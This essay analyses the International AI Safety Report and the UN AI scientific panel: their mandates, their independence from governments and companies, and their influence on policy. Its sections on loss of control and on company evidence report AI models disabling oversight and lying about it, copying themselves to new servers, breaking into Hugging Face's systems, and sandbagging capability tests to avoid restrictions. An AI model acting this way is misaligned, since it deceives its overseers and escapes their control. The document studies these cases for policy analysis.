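Scholars can judge the conditions for government action on AI before anyone knows what governments will do, which they could not do for smoking or ozone. Two international bodies have published assessments so far, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal has led both.

### Two bodies

Governments at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It is narrower than the first edition, focusing on "emerging risks"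 from the most capable systems and leaving out subjects such as copyright and environmental damage.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

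| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Abilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
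| Role of companies | 18 organisations in the industry reviewed drafts, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Four members work mainly for large American technology companies |
| Pace | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
| Policy recommendations | None on specific policies | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but they do not approve the text of either AI assessment. They still have some influence over the Safety Report through its advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated experts. The US government has the most power over the technology, since American institutions hold about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, but it has the weakest ties to both assessments. The published list for the Safety Report's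 panel includes China but not the United States, and the UN panel's two American members serve in a personal capacity.

Governments argued about this independence when they set up the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more say in nominating experts, but rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not settle the details, so they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the IPCC, all member governments meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

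Almost everyone agreed on keeping large technology companies at a distance. Oweke doubts that this is possible when four members are company employees. Those four cannot outvote the other thirty-six, and excluding them would have deprived the panel of knowledge that few outsiders have. The Ozone Trends Panel included a DuPont scientist, which probably made its findings harder for the company to dismiss. But that panel worked from ozone measurements that others could check, whereas much of the evidence on AI is held by the companies.

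Although the two AI assessments have separate mandates, they overlap too much to count as two independent opinions where they agree. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel worked on the 2026 Safety Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were both senior advisers to it. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report as evidence on several points.

### Losing control of AI systems

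Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They think this could happen only if the systems had the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people deployed them where they could do harm.

The evidence on loss of control that Bengio and colleagues cited in February came mainly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied code to new servers after researchers had presented the code as its own. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to replicate themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power. They also lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues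 concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

An AI system can tend to misbehave without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that led to the same behavior as the intended one only during training.

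By July the tone was more urgent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. It also wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions, and that cases of agents not following them were accumulating.

During the summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel devoted its first brief, on 21 September, to the breach. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

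The change since February partly reflects this new evidence and partly a change in definition. In the brief, loss of control begins once people can no longer *reliably* steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. A company that struggles for a day before stopping an agent could have lost control under the brief's definition but not under the Safety Report's. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that the next could be stopped. A minister who read only the two headlines could easily think that scientists had reversed their view in seven months.

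Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical failure of the model. They also question why it chose this incident and criticise it as opaque. They are right about the emphasis, since the panel called agents' adoption of their own goals the "more insidious and grave concern". But the panel also named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can fail to contain an agent that has a goal nobody intended.

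Courts and regulators already know how to hold a company liable for a break-in, so they can act on an assessment that stresses the company's conduct. An assessment that stresses the agent's goals mostly calls for research and new rules, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee those goals.

### How the two assessments handle disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about loss of control over AI. Some find it implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them, so new evidence on these questions would bear on it.

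The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but the section on agents in its report gives no opposing view of the danger. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Not requiring full endorsement avoids the problem of the 1964 smoking committee, where one member's objection kept the others from calling nicotine addictive. But readers cannot tell whether any of the forty members rejected a given sentence.

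Neither assessment gives a probability of losing control of AI. That probability is the most important number for comparing the expected loss with the cost of acting, so a government that wants to make the comparison has to supply its own estimate.

The UN panel reports disagreement about AI's effect on jobs more fully but draws one doubtful conclusion. It concludes that institutions change how AI affects work, citing a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. But Bengio and colleagues report that a national study in the United States also found no effect on overall employment. The contrast may therefore come from comparing young people in exposed jobs with a much wider group of workers, rather than from a difference between the countries.

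Forecasts for the whole economy differ far more. The UN panel cites estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. It also cites one scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a large survey of forecasts, most of the disagreement was about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress, rather than how fast AI would progress. Better tests of AI systems would therefore leave much of this dispute unresolved.

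### When clear evidence may come too late

Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for it. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened.

The earlier calculation left out the option of waiting. Keep the loss at 100 and the cost of acting at 40, and suppose that research will eventually show whether the danger is real. Let *x* be the chance that the answer comes too late to prevent the harm. A government that acts now pays 40. One that waits pays nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the government pays 40 when the answer comes in time and loses 100 when it does not. With a probability *p* that the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting is

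*p* × [40 × (1 − *x*) + 100 × *x*] = *p* × (40 + 60*x*)

If *p* is 0.6, the loss from waiting is 24 when the evidence is sure to come in time and 60 when it is sure to come too late. Acting now is better once *x* is above about 0.44. If *p* is 0.3, the loss from waiting is at most 30, and waiting is always better. An assessment can therefore change a government's decision by convincing it that the evidence will come too late, even if the assessment contains nothing new about how likely the danger is.

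The risk of acting too early has an equally large effect. If early rules would prevent only half the loss, acting now at a *p* of 0.6 costs 40 plus an expected 30 in remaining damage. The total of 70 is more than waiting costs even in the worst case.

Governments can ease the dilemma by paying for earlier evidence. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and compulsory incident reporting would lower *x* from 0.5 to 0.2. The cost of waiting would fall from 42 to about 31, and the cost of the government's best option would fall from 40 to 31. The reporting is worth having if it costs less than 9, even before the government knows whether the danger is real.

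### Evidence inside companies

Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The UN panel writes that these companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, although some disclosures are compulsory. The panel contrasts this arrangement with that for medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess under common standards.

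Cigarette companies also kept research to themselves, but scientists could study smokers without the companies' help. Outside scientists cannot study an AI model that a company has not released, or see how it behaved in training. The people assessing AI therefore depend on companies more than the 1964 committee on smoking did.

Even if a company gave assessors full access and shared every result in good faith, the results could mislead them, because some models can detect when they are being tested. In one evaluation, the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 included the question of whether it should "purposely sabotage" its own performance so that it would be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

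### A yearly report on a fast-moving technology

Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 for their February report. They wrote that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If it doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

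2^(*t*/*D*)

| Age of the evidence | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, when the Safety Report came out | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 14 months, just before the next yearly edition | 4 times | 11 times |
| 6 years, a typical IPCC cycle | About 1,250 times | About 260,000 times |

This trend may not last six years, and it covers only one kind of work. But a yearly report can be badly out of date before the next one appears. In April, two months after the Safety Report, an Anthropic model called Mythos found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The Firefox browser's developers, who had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, fixed 423 that April with help from advanced models.

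Statements about what AI *cannot* do go out of date fastest. A finding that models cannot yet carry out a long attack may be false within months, whereas it will remain true that models have deceived their testers. Assessors could set a review date for statements about what AI cannot do, or name the test result that would overturn them.

The UN panel publishes briefs to try to keep up with AI developments. It released an unedited version of its brief on the Hugging Face breach twelve weeks after its main report. Oweke notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for the sake of speed is reasonable if readers know which kind of document they have, but news stories about a "UN finding" seldom make the distinction.

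### Did governments act because of the assessments?

Governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the UN panel released its report. The resolution that created the panel had also created the dialogue, so the report did not prompt the meeting, but it gave delegates a common text. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). His remarks are direct evidence from the time that an official used the assessment to argue for action, although Guterres had championed the panel and did not need to be persuaded.

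Officials also discussed the Safety Report at a summit in India in February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes a session in which Bengio discussed the findings with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute. By the summer, both assessments had reached people with the power to act.

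In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and companies reached an accord in Washington. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and a summit took place in Bridgetown, Barbados. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none had become law.

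All of this came after both assessments, so they may have influenced it, but there are other possible causes. The summer's breach showed what agents could do, and the executives who asked for limits knew more about their own unreleased systems than either panel did. The Paris Call includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, which anyone who had followed the breach might have proposed. In September the UN panel was itself responding to the breach, which may therefore have prompted both the panel's brief and the political action that followed.

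Citations can show who read the assessments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance paper from November, cites both assessments in a single note. Drafting records would be better evidence that the assessments influenced the bills and the accord, if they showed someone relying on a panel's finding instead of an incident or a company's warning. A mention in a preamble would prove little, as the Copenhagen accord's citation of the IPCC showed.

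The assessments have probably helped to keep AI on the agenda so far, but there is little sign that they decided the content of any binding rule. Without them, the Geneva dialogue would still have met, and Congress would probably have had bills to consider given the year's events. But delegates in Geneva would have had less agreed language to draw on, and smaller governments would have relied more on what companies told them.

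### Companies that ask for limits

Cigarette makers fought the finding that smoking was dangerous, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicly agreed that AI may be dangerous. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival while the danger stays the same. The two countries in the earlier example of a harmful chemical face a similar problem.

Publishing an assessment adds little common knowledge here, because the executives have already warned one another in public. They lack assurance that rivals would keep a promise to slow down, and providing it would take inspections and penalties rather than another report.

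David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford costly tests more easily than a new one can. DuPont also had commercial reasons to want worldwide limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. Legislators can judge a proposed rule by whether it would have stopped its sponsor from doing something profitable.

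### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The table applies the six conditions from the comparison of earlier assessments to AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New finding | Partly | The main reports summarise known research, but the brief on the breach analysed a new event |
| Legal power | Partly | European law provides for reports of serious incidents, but the United States has no regulator of the kind Congress is considering |
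| Affordable substitutes | Partly | AI built for one task is easier to regulate and can replace general-purpose AI in some uses |
| Divided industry | Partly | Some companies signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not |
| Counter-assessment | ? | Critics dispute the UN panel's framing, but an essay is not a rival review |
| Calendar | Partly | The panel reports yearly to a dialogue that can discuss rules but not impose them |

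Substitutes for general AI systems deserve more attention than they usually get. The UN panel found that an AI tool for diagnosis can fit within existing medical regulation, while a general chatbot that also answers health questions fits less easily. A hospital can often choose the narrower tool, but a company competing to build the most capable general system has no comparable alternative.

Among the earlier cases, the AI assessments most resemble the IPCC's full reports, which preceded treaties with modest emissions cuts. Nine cases are too few to support a forecast, but they suggest two possibilities. If legal power matters as much as it seemed to, the first firm action based on an AI assessment will come from an authority that already has a decision to make, probably a national or European one. If scheduled meetings matter more, the next test is the second Global Dialogue in New York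 in May 2027, which the panel's next annual report is to inform, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

### Should AI have its own IPCC?

The first argument for a body closer to the IPCC is that governments find it hard to dispute wording they have approved. They can ignore the current UN panel more easily because its report states that it does not represent the official views of any government.

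Developing countries have a further reason to want a larger role for governments. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Few have the staff to examine an advanced model themselves. An assembly of all governments would let them help choose the questions. These could include how poorly safeguards work in their languages, as well as how the most advanced agents behave. In Cash and colleagues' terms, such a body might gain salience and legitimacy.

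One argument against having governments approve AI assessments line by line is that it takes time. The Council on Foreign Relations puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, partly because governments and experts review several drafts. An AI body could work faster, but line-by-line approval would also give each government a chance to remove findings that embarrass it. The governments with the most to hide about AI would be those whose companies lead the field. The United States opposed even a panel whose findings no government can edit. Approval rights might give it a reason to take part, but it could also use them to obstruct the panel's work.

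A mixed arrangement could keep some of the advantages of both approaches. The experts would publish at their own pace, as they do now, without waiting for governments. Once a year, at the Global Dialogue, governments would try to approve a page or two of the findings. The experts' full text would stand even if they failed, and any government that blocked a finding would have to do so in front of the others.

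The IPCC can rely largely on published research because thousands of independent scientists measure the climate. Assessors of AI would need evidence held by companies, and therefore a legal right to see safety tests and incident records, with protection for trade secrets and for details that could help an attacker. Without that right, even a body with all of the IPCC's procedures would ask governments to approve, line by line, conclusions drawn largely from what the companies had chosen to disclose. Only governments with authority over the companies can grant the right, and most of the leading companies are in the United States and China.
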